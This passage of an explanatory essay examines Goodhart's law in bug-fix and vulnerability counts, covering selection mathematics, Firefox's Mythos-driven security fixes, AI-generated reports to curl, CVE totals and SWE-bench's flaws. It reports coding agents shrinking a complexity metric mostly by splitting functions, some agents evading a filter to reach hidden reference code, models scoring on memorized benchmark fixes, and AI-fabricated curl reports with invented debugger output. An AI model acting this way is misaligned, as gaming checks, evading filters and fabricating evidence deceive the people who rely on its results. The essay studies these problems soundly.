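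Goodhart returned to this variant many years later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper considers a prediction formula built from honest data and then applied to people who can alter their own data at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squares of the formula's weights. With a single input, if each recorded fix adds *b* points to a programmer's rating, the programmer will pad the count by an amount proportional to *b*. Each padded fix adds *b* points, so the rating is too high by an amount proportional to *b*². A company that doubles the weight of bug fixes in its performance reviews should therefore expect four times the bias.

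### Cheating and honest effort

In *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, Hillel Wayne distinguishes a weak version of the law from a strong one. The weak version is that people game metrics, for example by closing bugs spuriously to get the number of open ones down. The strong version is that even completely honest pursuit of a metric harms the goal if people take it far enough, because the metric never was the goal. Wayne believes the strong version, mostly because of the peacock. Peahens choose mates with fine plumage, which roughly indicates fitness, and over generations the plumage becomes the point, at some cost to the fitness of the birds. No peacock is cheating. (Wayne adds in a footnote that scientists still argue about what the tail is for.)

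The strong version matters more for bug counts, since most programmers are not frauds. But Wayne calls the harm inescapable, and this is partly a mathematical claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, tested a version of it. They write the measure as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the two. For most of their results, they assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Someone then keeps only the options with the highest *M*, say the top 10% and then the top 1%. The question is what happens to *G* as the selection gets stricter. Nobody in the model cheats or even reacts.

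The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. They are much more common in a power law than in a bell curve, where they are very rare.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Effect of ever stricter selection on *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps improving, but *M* very slowly becomes less informative |
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
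| Limited range | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to where it would be with no selection |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | *M* becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail | Among the top options, higher *M* goes with lower *G* |

Independent noise can make a high score a bad sign because an option with a poor *G* needs a larger discrepancy to pass the bar, and under a power law, the larger the discrepancy needed, the further it is likely to overshoot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the average score of options with true value *g* that pass a high bar *m* as *m* + (*m* − *g*)/(*β* − 2), where *β* is larger when extremes are rarer. With a bar of 10 and *β* equal to 5, the best options (*g* = 1) average 13 and the worst (*g* = 0) average about 13.3.

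So honest selection can do harm, but it doesn't always. With bell curves, selection keeps producing small gains however long it continues. This counts against "inescapable", but not decisively, because Wayne also has in mind people who change their behavior. When programmers spend hours on trivial bugs, they have less time for other things, and the model doesn't account for time.

A high correlation offers less protection than one might think. For power-law discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, that means stopping at the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. (The harm starts much later if the goal also follows a power law.)

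They also simulated a choice among 100,000 recommendation algorithms, using a measure that correlated 0.8 with users' true satisfaction but underestimated how addictive the content would be. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, while the best available algorithm had 56,539.

For teams of similar size that write code by hand, a bell curve may fairly describe the noise in bug-fix counts. Coding agents make a thick tail more likely, because a few teams could merge fifty times as many changes as the rest. The team with the most fixes would then usually be the team with the most changes. If speed were unrelated to quality, that team's software would be about average, and selecting teams by fix count would neither raise nor lower quality.

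But velocity probably affects quality, if only because it overwhelms reviewers, so the independence assumption fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that without this assumption the harm can be unlimited, even if the discrepancy averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. This happens when the discrepancy has the thickest tails for the worst options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption. In one of its examples, maximising the measure minimises the goal, and the goal falls faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. So to tell whether rewarding high fix counts is harmful, we need data on whether the teams with the most inflated counts have worse software, as well as the overall shape of the discrepancy's distribution.

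### An experiment with coding agents

Another of Wayne's examples of a proxy is cyclomatic complexity, the number of branches in a function (a named block of code) plus one. Programmers use it to judge how readable code is. Wayne warns that too many small functions can make a program harder to follow as a whole, even if each one is simple. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) have since run an experiment in which coding agents saw this number while they worked.

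Four models took part, two with downloadable weights (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two without (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5). In one condition, the agent received a message after each turn in which it changed code, listing the functions it had just changed that had a complexity above 6 and asking it to simplify them. In another, it received a list of changed lines that its own tests didn't run, and in a third it received both lists. A control group got only a general reminder, equally often, to write readable and well-tested code, and a last group got no messages. The agents worked on three sets of tasks: rebuilding 25 Python libraries from their specifications (Commit0), extending a program through three to eight rounds of new requirements (SlopCodeBench), and updating existing projects to their next release (SWE-EVO).

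The researchers measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. They also ran hidden tests to see whether the code worked.

The agents followed the instructions in the messages. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna's erosion was about 70% with the reminder alone, and the complexity list lowered it by 69 percentage points. DeepSeek's was 43%, and the list removed almost all of it. On Commit0, the list cut DeepSeek's erosion by about half, from 25%. The effects were much smaller on SWE-EVO, where most of the code already existed.

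The hidden tests showed no detectable gain. Averaged over the four models, the complexity list raised the share of tests passed by 1.0 percentage points on Commit0 and 0.3 on SlopCodeBench, both well within the margin of error. The two lists together may have done slight harm on SlopCodeBench, where one analysis found 18% lower odds of passing a test. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in larger programs that agents extend for longer, but they haven't tested this.

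An agent can lower the erosion metric by splitting a complicated function into pieces without removing any branches. To check for this, the researchers recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of the function that called it. On Commit0, only 3% to 46% of the reduction remained. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Most of the improvement in the metric therefore came with function splitting.

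Splitting functions can still be useful. When the researchers read 20 of the largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, they judged that 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. On SlopCodeBench, the total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, which splitting can't explain. On Commit0, it fell by 16% for Luna and barely changed for DeepSeek and GLM. The code probably got somewhat simpler, but by far less than the near disappearance of erosion on SlopCodeBench would suggest.

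The inflated fix count is close to Wayne's strong version of Goodhart's law, but without the harm. The agents openly pursued the number they were given, and it improved much more than the code did. The weak version appeared in the same experiment on Commit0, where some agents got around a filter to reach hidden material or finished library code. The researchers threw out 36 runs because of this.

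### If nobody saw the number

The control group in this experiment did the same tasks without seeing the metric. A similar test for an inflated fix count is to ask which part of the inflation would remain if nobody, including managers, saw the number. Managers can optimise a count by choosing teams and tools, even if the programmers have never heard of it.

In the flow model, the entire rise from 8.7 fixes to 37.6 would remain even if the count were not published, because it comes from exposure. But suppose management sees the count quadruple, concludes that the coding agents are improving the software, and pays for enough of them to double output from 1,000 to 2,000 changes a month. At the same rates, the team would record 75.3 fixes a month and leave behind 32.3 defects instead of 16.1. If management would otherwise have stopped at 1,000 changes, half of those fixes exist only because it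 saw the count. They are a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, although nobody cheated and every fix was real. Any extra fixes that programmers recorded by splitting repairs to look busier would disappear if the count were no longer published.

Some of the fixes that disappear when the bug list is hidden can be real, because seeing 300 old bugs on a list may embarrass a team into fixing them. Someone would still have to check what the extra fixes repaired.

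A company could run the test properly by hiding the count from some randomly chosen teams and their managers. Otherwise, it could compare the count with a similar number that nobody uses as a target, as Goodhart did with the other measures of money. Suppose the number of fixes in the tracker doubles after management starts rewarding them, but the number of commits that repair something, which nobody reports to management, stays flat. Then people have probably changed how they record their work. If both numbers double, the extra repairs are probably real, but they could be repairs to old bugs or new ones.

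## What a count of bugs found measures

People can only fix bugs that have been found, so a rise in fixes may only mean that people are searching harder. The number of bugs found in a month depends on how many the code contains, how much skill and effort go into the search, and what counts as one bug. In a program with 1,000 latent bugs, a search that catches 2% finds 20 and one that catches 40% finds 400, even though the code is the same. Someone then has to decide whether ten crashes with the same cause are ten bugs or one, and whether to count a crash that no user is likely to see.

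The program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. On August 24, 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, posted that Anthropic's Mythos model could find no more vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker might exploit) in it and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none either. The security company Aisle then ran its own AI system on almost the same code, and by the next day Stenberg had 29 reports from it. Six became officially recorded vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). That article is Aisle's advertisement for its own product, but Stenberg's posts are public and dated. The first two tools' empty lists showed only that those tools could find nothing more, since vulnerabilities remained in the code.

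### Firefox in April 2026

The best-known jump in a bug count comes from Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security bugs fixed in April 2026, most of them found with an early version of Mythos that Anthropic had given to a limited group of software makers. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, lists the monthly totals from Mozilla's chart. They stayed between 17 and 31 in 2025, then rose from 25 in January 2026 to 61 in February and 76 in March. April's total exceeds the 258 for all of 2025.

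| How people found the bug | Fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos, with the fix in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos, with the fix in another release | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |

(Mozilla gives a total of 111 for the last three rows and says they are roughly equal. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what crashes it.)

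Mozilla's AI searches therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs. The other 78 or so are still more than three times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5, which includes bugs found by every method. Some outside reporters probably used AI too, since Mozilla says outside reports had risen a lot in the preceding months.

Mozilla had earlier tried AI code audits with models such as GPT-4, but gave up on using them widely because of false alarms. In the new system, Mozilla tells a model that a particular file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case that triggers it. If the model can't produce a working test case, the system can discard the suspected bug. Mozilla first ran this with Claude Opus 4.6, watching the model work and adjusting the instructions, then spread the search over many virtual machines and switched to Mythos when it became available. More than 100 people contributed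 code. The model, the method, the computing power and the number of people all changed within a few months, so we can't tell from the monthly totals how much each contributed.

The logs also contain favorable evidence about Firefox's quality that no count of bugs would include. In earlier years, some outside researchers escaped Firefox's protections by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit. Mozilla froze the templates by default instead of repairing each flaw separately. It then saw in the logs that the AI had tried that route many times and failed.

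### What Mozilla counted

Of the 271 bugs Mythos found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated first. A low bug is a nuisance, such as a crash that does no further harm.

Mozilla bases a bug's rating on symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already freed, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit them. It generally doesn't build an attack to check, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has a working one. A real attacker would usually need to use several bugs in sequence, because Firefox handles web page content in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges. Several of the bugs that Mozilla published are sandbox escapes, which help only an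 attacker who has already taken over a process inside the sandbox. When searching for these, the model could alter Firefox's source code, as long as the altered part ran only inside the sandbox.

This policy is sensible for deciding what to repair, because proving a bug harmless takes time, the proof may be wrong, and the engineer could fix another bug instead. But it means that 180 is the number of flaws that might have been dangerous, and nobody knows how many of them were.

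The number of entries in the public record was much smaller. Vulnerabilities usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them in a shared international list. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVE numbers, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Of the 316, 45 came from fuzzing, manual inspection or other models.

At the end of its account, Mozilla answers both the complaint that the public list doesn't show 271 bugs and the complaint that a high rating isn't an attack. The strongest defence of the comparison with 2025 would be that Mozilla applied the same standard all along, because then even a generous standard couldn't have produced the rise. Mozilla doesn't quite say this, but it describes a fixed set of definitions, a practice of rating bugs by their symptoms, and a reward programme for outsiders that has similar rules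 about sandbox escapes. A human who submitted the same escape could therefore have expected similar treatment.

A constant standard rules out the simplest form of inflation, in which someone starts calling more things bugs. It doesn't guarantee that the average bug is as serious as before, because AI and fuzzing find different kinds of bugs. Suppose that one in five of the 2025 bugs could have led to an attack, but only one in 20 of April's. Then the number of dangerous bugs fixed per month would have risen from about four to about 21, a factor of five, while the total rose by a factor of 20. These shares are invented, and the dangerous share could just as easily have risen, since Mozilla says that sandbox escapes are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing.

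### How old the bugs were

Mozilla published 12 of the reports. One concerns a 15-year-old bug in the code for a caption element on web forms, and another a 20-year-old bug in XSLT, an old language for transforming documents. The fuzzers had missed a third bug "for years". The 15- and 20-year-old bugs predate coding agents, so a recent increase in code velocity can't explain them.

The 12 reports are weak evidence about the other 400 or so bugs. Mozilla calls its selection "somewhat arbitrary" and chose reports from a range of browser components to show the depth and diversity of the findings, which makes very old bugs attractive choices. It gives exact ages for only two of the 12. Even a random selection of 12 wouldn't show whether new code is getting worse. Suppose a browser's undiscovered bugs all came from the past 20 years, with three from last year for every one from each earlier year.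 Last year would still account for only three bugs in every 22, so a random dozen would typically contain one or two of them and about ten older ones. A first thorough search of old software will turn up mostly old bugs even if new code is getting worse.

The timing is better evidence. Fixes jumped from 76 in March to 423 in April. For new code to explain that, Firefox's programmers would have had to introduce hundreds of extra security bugs within a few months at most, and Mozilla would have had to find nearly all of them straight away. Mozilla had also just gained a much stronger way of searching for bugs. So the jump almost certainly came from removing old bugs, like the recent rise in fixes to the Linux kernel.

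But a large number of old bugs can hide a smaller increase in new ones. If recent code contributed 20 bugs to one month's total and 60 to the next, nobody would notice the difference in a total of 400. To detect it, Mozilla would need the date each bug was introduced, which Beale had for the kernel.

Stenberg suggests tracking the age of newly reported bugs. He reasons that AI tools find existing bugs, so if they were close to finding them all, only mistakes from the past few weeks would soon be left. The curl project records how long each vulnerability existed before somebody reported it. Neither the typical age nor the rate of bug fixes had started to fall, so Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He adds that data from one project is weak evidence.

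### Firefox after April

Later Firefox totals are hard to compare with April's. CESNET's Czech security bulletin *Mozilla opravuje přes 30 zranitelností* reports that Mozilla fixed just over 30 vulnerabilities across several products with Firefox 155 in early September. At the end of that month, Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reported 76 in Firefox alone. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counts 167 security fixes in Firefox 159, released in late October.

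The count appears to have risen fivefold in two months, but Mozilla had also changed how it counts. According to a note in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated October 13, Mozilla now issues an advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of putting them all under a single CVE number. Under that rule, the 316 bugs in Firefox 150 would have filled 316 entries. Firefox has also released new versions more often since September, so each release covers less time, whereas the 423 was a monthly figure.

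Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone aren't a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover themselves. They also announce that Mozilla has changed its own numbering rules ahead of a change it expects in the international ones.

The search was also continuing with new tools. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported OpenAI's count in November, although TecStudio's headline credits OpenAI's AI with all 167 fixes. Mozilla had said in the spring that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs, and the later discoveries evidently confirmed this.

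### Cheap reports at curl

Mozilla mostly searched its own code and threw out findings it couldn't reproduce. Most open-source projects instead get reports from strangers, which someone on the project has to check. For years curl offered a bug bounty for vulnerability reports because finding a flaw took a person a lot of time. AI made reports quick to write but didn't reduce the work of checking them.

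In 2025 many of the reports sent to curl's bug bounty were fabricated. The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) include an example that names a function that doesn't exist and describes a crash that doesn't happen, with made-up output from a debugging tool as proof. Curl received so many junk reports that it ended the bounty on February 1, 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

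Within weeks the reports had improved. In March, curl went back to HackerOne, the website through which it had previously taken reports, and the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*. Asked what the project had done to cause this, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October invented reports had practically disappeared, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

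The number of reports kept growing. In May, curl was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg's figures in Willison (2026), in *The pressure*. For several days in October, it got about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If curl had published only the number of reports, readers would have seen a steady rise, even though many reports were worthless in one year and most pointed to something real in another.

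Even so, "something real" is usually not a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models come up with crazy combinations of curl's many options. Some are combinations nobody would use in practice, and others fail every time, so any programmer who tried them would notice at once. The project can't just ignore minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE system has an appeals process and somebody else would assign the CVE number. Instead, it has been gradually getting stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

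In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl a single email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdicts:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- three were not bugs at all;
- one had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

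The same email therefore contained 45 vulnerabilities by the scanner's count, five by curl's, and 41 if every real problem is counted. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but far too eager to use the word "vulnerability". Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% here. Part of that difference comes from curl's stricter standard, so the two figures don't measure the scanner alone. Stenberg also says that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, whereas people usually report a bug because it got in their way. Fixing a problem that no user has run into does less good, on average, but adds just as much to the count.

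### Duplicates and filtered findings

Other projects have had the same trouble. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some were now getting hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, closes around 95% of its reports, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects). Many of the reports come with a demonstration that runs. This proves that the program does something, but the maintainers still have to decide whether the program was supposed to prevent it.

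Many reports are also repeats. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* relates that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the kernel's security mailing list had become nearly unmanageable, with "enormous duplication" from people finding the same things with the same tools. Overlap between independent searches can help estimate how many bugs nobody has found yet. But in a plain tally of reports, one bug reported by 20 people counts as 20 bugs.

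Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixing anything.

GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and its owner, Microsoft, tried doing this work for the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers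 confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project. By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in an official release.

Someone could therefore describe the pilot with a figure in the thousands, or with 99, 55 or 14. Users care most about the 14. The figure in the thousands is the easiest to produce, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many findings were wrong, how many were repeats and how many were merely unimportant.

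Companies don't always publish how many candidate bugs they filtered out. iTnews noted in *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* that Microsoft announced its AI scanner had found 16 Windows vulnerabilities but didn't say how many candidates it had started with. In a separate test, the scanner found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a piece of code and raised no false alarms. That is impressive, but Microsoft already knew which findings would be correct, whereas someone has to work that out when the scanner runs on real code.

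### When people find bugs faster than they fix them

Mozilla shipped hundreds of fixes in a month. In *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April*, heise online doubted that every software maker could or would do the same, and Microsoft soon had trouble keeping up.

Dudley and Burke of ProPublica viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting from mid-May 2026, slides and other documents. Their story, on Techdirt's *bug patching* page, describes engineers in what one manager called "a mad dash" to repair the bugs that the model Mythos was finding. In April alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations. It found even more in the first half of May.

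The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August, and then fix about 300 moderate ones. The documents didn't cover low-severity bugs. Microsoft had also found hundreds of critical or important bugs in other popular products, including Teams and Copilot, and hadn't fixed most of them by mid-May. It later declined to tell ProPublica how many it had fixed since, and defended its priorities, saying they were based on how easily attackers could exploit a bug and how an attack would affect customers.

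A count of SharePoint's fixes that spring would have measured mainly how fast the team could fix bugs. The team resembled the one in the flow model that could fix only 20 bugs a month, except that here the surge in bugs came from better searching, not faster coding. Fixes also come later than finds. Some of the record number of security bugs that Microsoft disclosed in July had probably been waiting since the spring, so a monthly chart of fixes would show the peak too late.

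Putting off fixes for minor bugs may be riskier than it used to be, because Mythos can combine several of them into one serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, told ProPublica that Microsoft's approach might underestimate this risk. Microsoft replied that it has long taken such combinations into account. If Nguyen is right, severity ratings that treat each bug separately are a poor way to weight a bug count. But rushing fixes can introduce new bugs, as it did in rsync, a file-copying program that had regressions after a round of security reports.

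Trail of Bits, a security company with an AI bug-hunting initiative for open-source software, publishes its totals by status. Of 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, 466 had a fix merged into the project and 213 had one awaiting approval. The other 1,357 had only been reported or confirmed. The total includes reports that the projects examined and closed, so the 1,570 without a merged fix can't be read as a backlog of real bugs. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) credits Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, with more than 20,000 findings and more than 2,000 patches. The difference between those figures can't be read as a backlog either, because part of Athena's purpose is to remove duplicates and a single patch can settle several findings.

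### Industry-wide totals

The national and international totals combine all of this. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws from January to July 27, 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026). Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, compared with 309 a year earlier. For Google's Chrome browser, the equivalent figures were 433 and 11. Alpha-Omega's guide, citing a CVE-tracking site, reports 88,601 new CVE numbers by October 29, up 125% on the same date in 2025.

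The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a comment that people had found 3% of all the critical bugs in history within the past month. A reader replied that this was good news, because the bugs were probably there already and people were now closing them faster than ever (both on the page of Schneier (2026), *AI Vulnerability Finding*). The evidence supports the reader for old, heavily examined programs such as Firefox and curl, but the same doesn't follow for the total, which also includes software that people wrote last month, some of it with coding agents. An identifier records when somebody registered a flaw, so the total would rise in the same way if half the new entries came from new code.

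The total also depends on who registers flaws. The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for a group of JavaScript projects, went from three CVEs in 2025 to almost 150 by the autumn of 2026. It was introducing more projects to the process during that time, so some of the increase may come from projects that had never used it before. Mozilla's new rule adds entries without adding bugs. The totals still give people who install updates a rough guide to the work ahead, though one update can fix hundreds of flaws.

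Counts of bugs found are a poor guide to danger. Up to July, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used had grown no faster than before, despite all the new discoveries. The new finds may have been mostly minor, or companies may have repaired them before anyone could use them. This could change, because attackers were getting quicker. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future put the average time they took to exploit a vulnerability at 24 hours, down from 72 the year before.

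Google itself reported 401 of the 433 Chrome vulnerabilities. A company that searches its own code thoroughly and publishes every flaw it finds will appear to have a worse record than one that never searches, or one that fixes flaws without disclosing them.

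## What counts as a bug fixed, for people and for AI agents

A fix seems more solid than a report, because it suggests that somebody found a real problem and dealt with it. But people use the word "fixed" for several different things. Take the calendar application that dropped a nurse's night shift. Suppose the faulty code compares only times of day, so a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. appears to end before it begins, and the program discards it. The programmer who gets the report could do any of the following:

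| Response | What the tracker shows | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close the report because the nurse didn't say which version she used | Closed | Every event that runs past midnight disappears |
| Write a test for a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and code that handles exactly those times | Fixed, with a passing test | A shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. disappears |
| Put missing events back on the screen from a backup copy | Fixed | Reminders and payroll still leave out the shift |
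| Compare dates as well as times | Fixed | Nothing that anyone knows of |

Only the last response removes the cause, but three of the four add one to the bug-fix count. The first also adds one if the manager counts closed reports. The number of closed reports can differ a lot from the number of bugs fixed. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked at five years of tickets for Django, a popular framework for building websites. Of the 1,988 tickets classified as bugs, 947 were marked "fixed". The other 1,041 were either still open or had been closed for another reason.

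Removing a symptom can be the right thing to do on a Friday evening, when the nurses need their rota by morning. It becomes a problem if the team marks the bug as fixed and nobody goes back to fix the cause. When someone in payroll reports missing overtime a month later, the team logs it as a new bug and gets credit for a second fix for the same fault.

### How people raise their own numbers

In a Dilbert strip from November 1995, the boss offers the programmers ten dollars for every bug they find and fix, and one of them, Wally, says he is going to write himself a new minivan that afternoon. Cook, who once managed a software team, likewise says that paying developers to fix bugs can encourage them to create bugs, an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

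Few programmers would plant bugs for money, but there are easier ways to look productive. A programmer can split one repair into five reports, relabel a small feature request as a bug, or spend the week fixing spelling mistakes in menus instead of a fault that corrupts data.

A programmer can also make the number of open bugs look better without fixing any. In the story that Raymond Chen tells in his Microsoft post, an automated process collected the bug statistics at 4 a.m., and management used them to judge the state of the project. A friend of Chen's had fixed a few bugs late one night and checked the list to enjoy seeing the number go down, but it had gone up. A colleague who was also working late had been reassigning bugs to other people, with a comment that the problem seemed to lie in their part of the program. It worked best on people who already had so many bugs that they might not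 notice another. (Chen doesn't place the story at Microsoft. The friend was describing a project from several jobs earlier.)

Some teams try to avoid these problems by tracking a balance. Herman, in *How do we measure software bugs in a healthier way?*, describes an employer's "Zero Bug Balance", which works like a bank account:

new balance = old balance + bugs found − bugs fixed

A bug balance above zero is bad, and a rising one is worse. Programmers can keep it down by fixing bugs or by not reporting them. After a period with poor numbers, Herman was warned about labelling problems as "bugs". People sometimes filed the problem under another name, or made a mental note and forgot it until it happened again. The balance also gives every bug the same weight, so reducing a severe bug to a minor annoyance doesn't lower it.

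The balance doesn't distinguish the cleanup team from the feature team either. If the cleanup team finds and fixes 40 old bugs this month, and the feature team introduces, finds and fixes 40 new ones, neither team's balance changes. A team that stops testing will have an excellent balance until users report the bugs it missed.

Herman's proposed replacement adds the bugs found to the bugs fixed, which removes the penalty for reporting. Herman admits that a bored engineer could game it by filing many small bugs instead of one. The metric would also work poorly when code velocity rises, since the feature team would score 80 for finding and fixing its own 40 mistakes.

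These accounts are two anecdotes, a warning and a cartoon. They show that people can manipulate bug counts, and roughly how, but they contain no data on how often it happens.

### Paying for the part one can measure

An honest programmer who responds sensibly to a bonus can also do harm. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Time and attention are limited, so extra effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. If the employer pays for the measured task, the worker does more of it and less of the other, even if the other matters more.

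Suppose a programmer spends ten hours a week fixing reported bugs and ten hours testing new changes before release. The company counts fixes but can't count the bugs that testing prevents. It introduces a bonus for fixes, and the programmer now spends 14 hours fixing and eight testing. If an hour of testing prevents twice as much harm as an hour of fixing removes, the four extra hours of fixing only make up for the two lost hours of testing, and the company has paid the bonus without reducing the total harm from bugs.

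With some simplifying assumptions, including a bonus proportional to measured output, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

*b* = (*V*₁ − *kV*₂) / (1 + *rcσ*²)

Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values to the company of an extra hour on the measured and the unmeasured task, and *k* is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for every hour the measured one gains. The best bonus in the example is zero because *k* is one half and *V*₂ is twice *V*₁. If testing were any more valuable, the company would do better to penalise fixes than to reward them. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (*σ*²), when the worker dislikes risk (*r*), or when the worker's reluctance to put in another hour rises steeply (*c*).

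The result doesn't rule out bonuses for fixes. A company that employs dedicated testers, and measures them separately, may have a small *k*. But a programmer who supervises coding agents has a lot of unmeasured work, such as reading what the agents wrote, and can easily skip it to get more fixes merged. Coding agents also make the count noisier, since it rises and falls with the volume of code. Both changes are reasons to make the bonus smaller, even though the number of fixes has gone up.

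### When "fixed" means that the tests pass

Developers train and grade coding agents on results that a computer can check. For bug fixes, that usually means running tests. The best-known example is SWE-bench, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, and has to produce a change without seeing the tests that will decide its score.

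Two sets of tests check the model's change. The first set failed on the old code and passed after the human repair, so it should detect whether the bug is gone. The second set passed both before and after the repair, so it should detect whether the change broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Nobody reads the code, so a model that removes the cause of the bug gets the same credit as one that handles only the tested cases.

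In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI audited 138 benchmark problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One imported a function by the name the human programmer had chosen, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. Other tests went beyond the problem described. For example, one description gave a single bug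 in a mathematical function, but the tests checked for three.

These flaws cause real fixes to go uncounted. OpenAI found that models can also get credit for fixes they memorized. For some problems, all the leading models it tested could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the description, which shows that those problems were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning referred to memorized release notes that introduced the feature the tests required.

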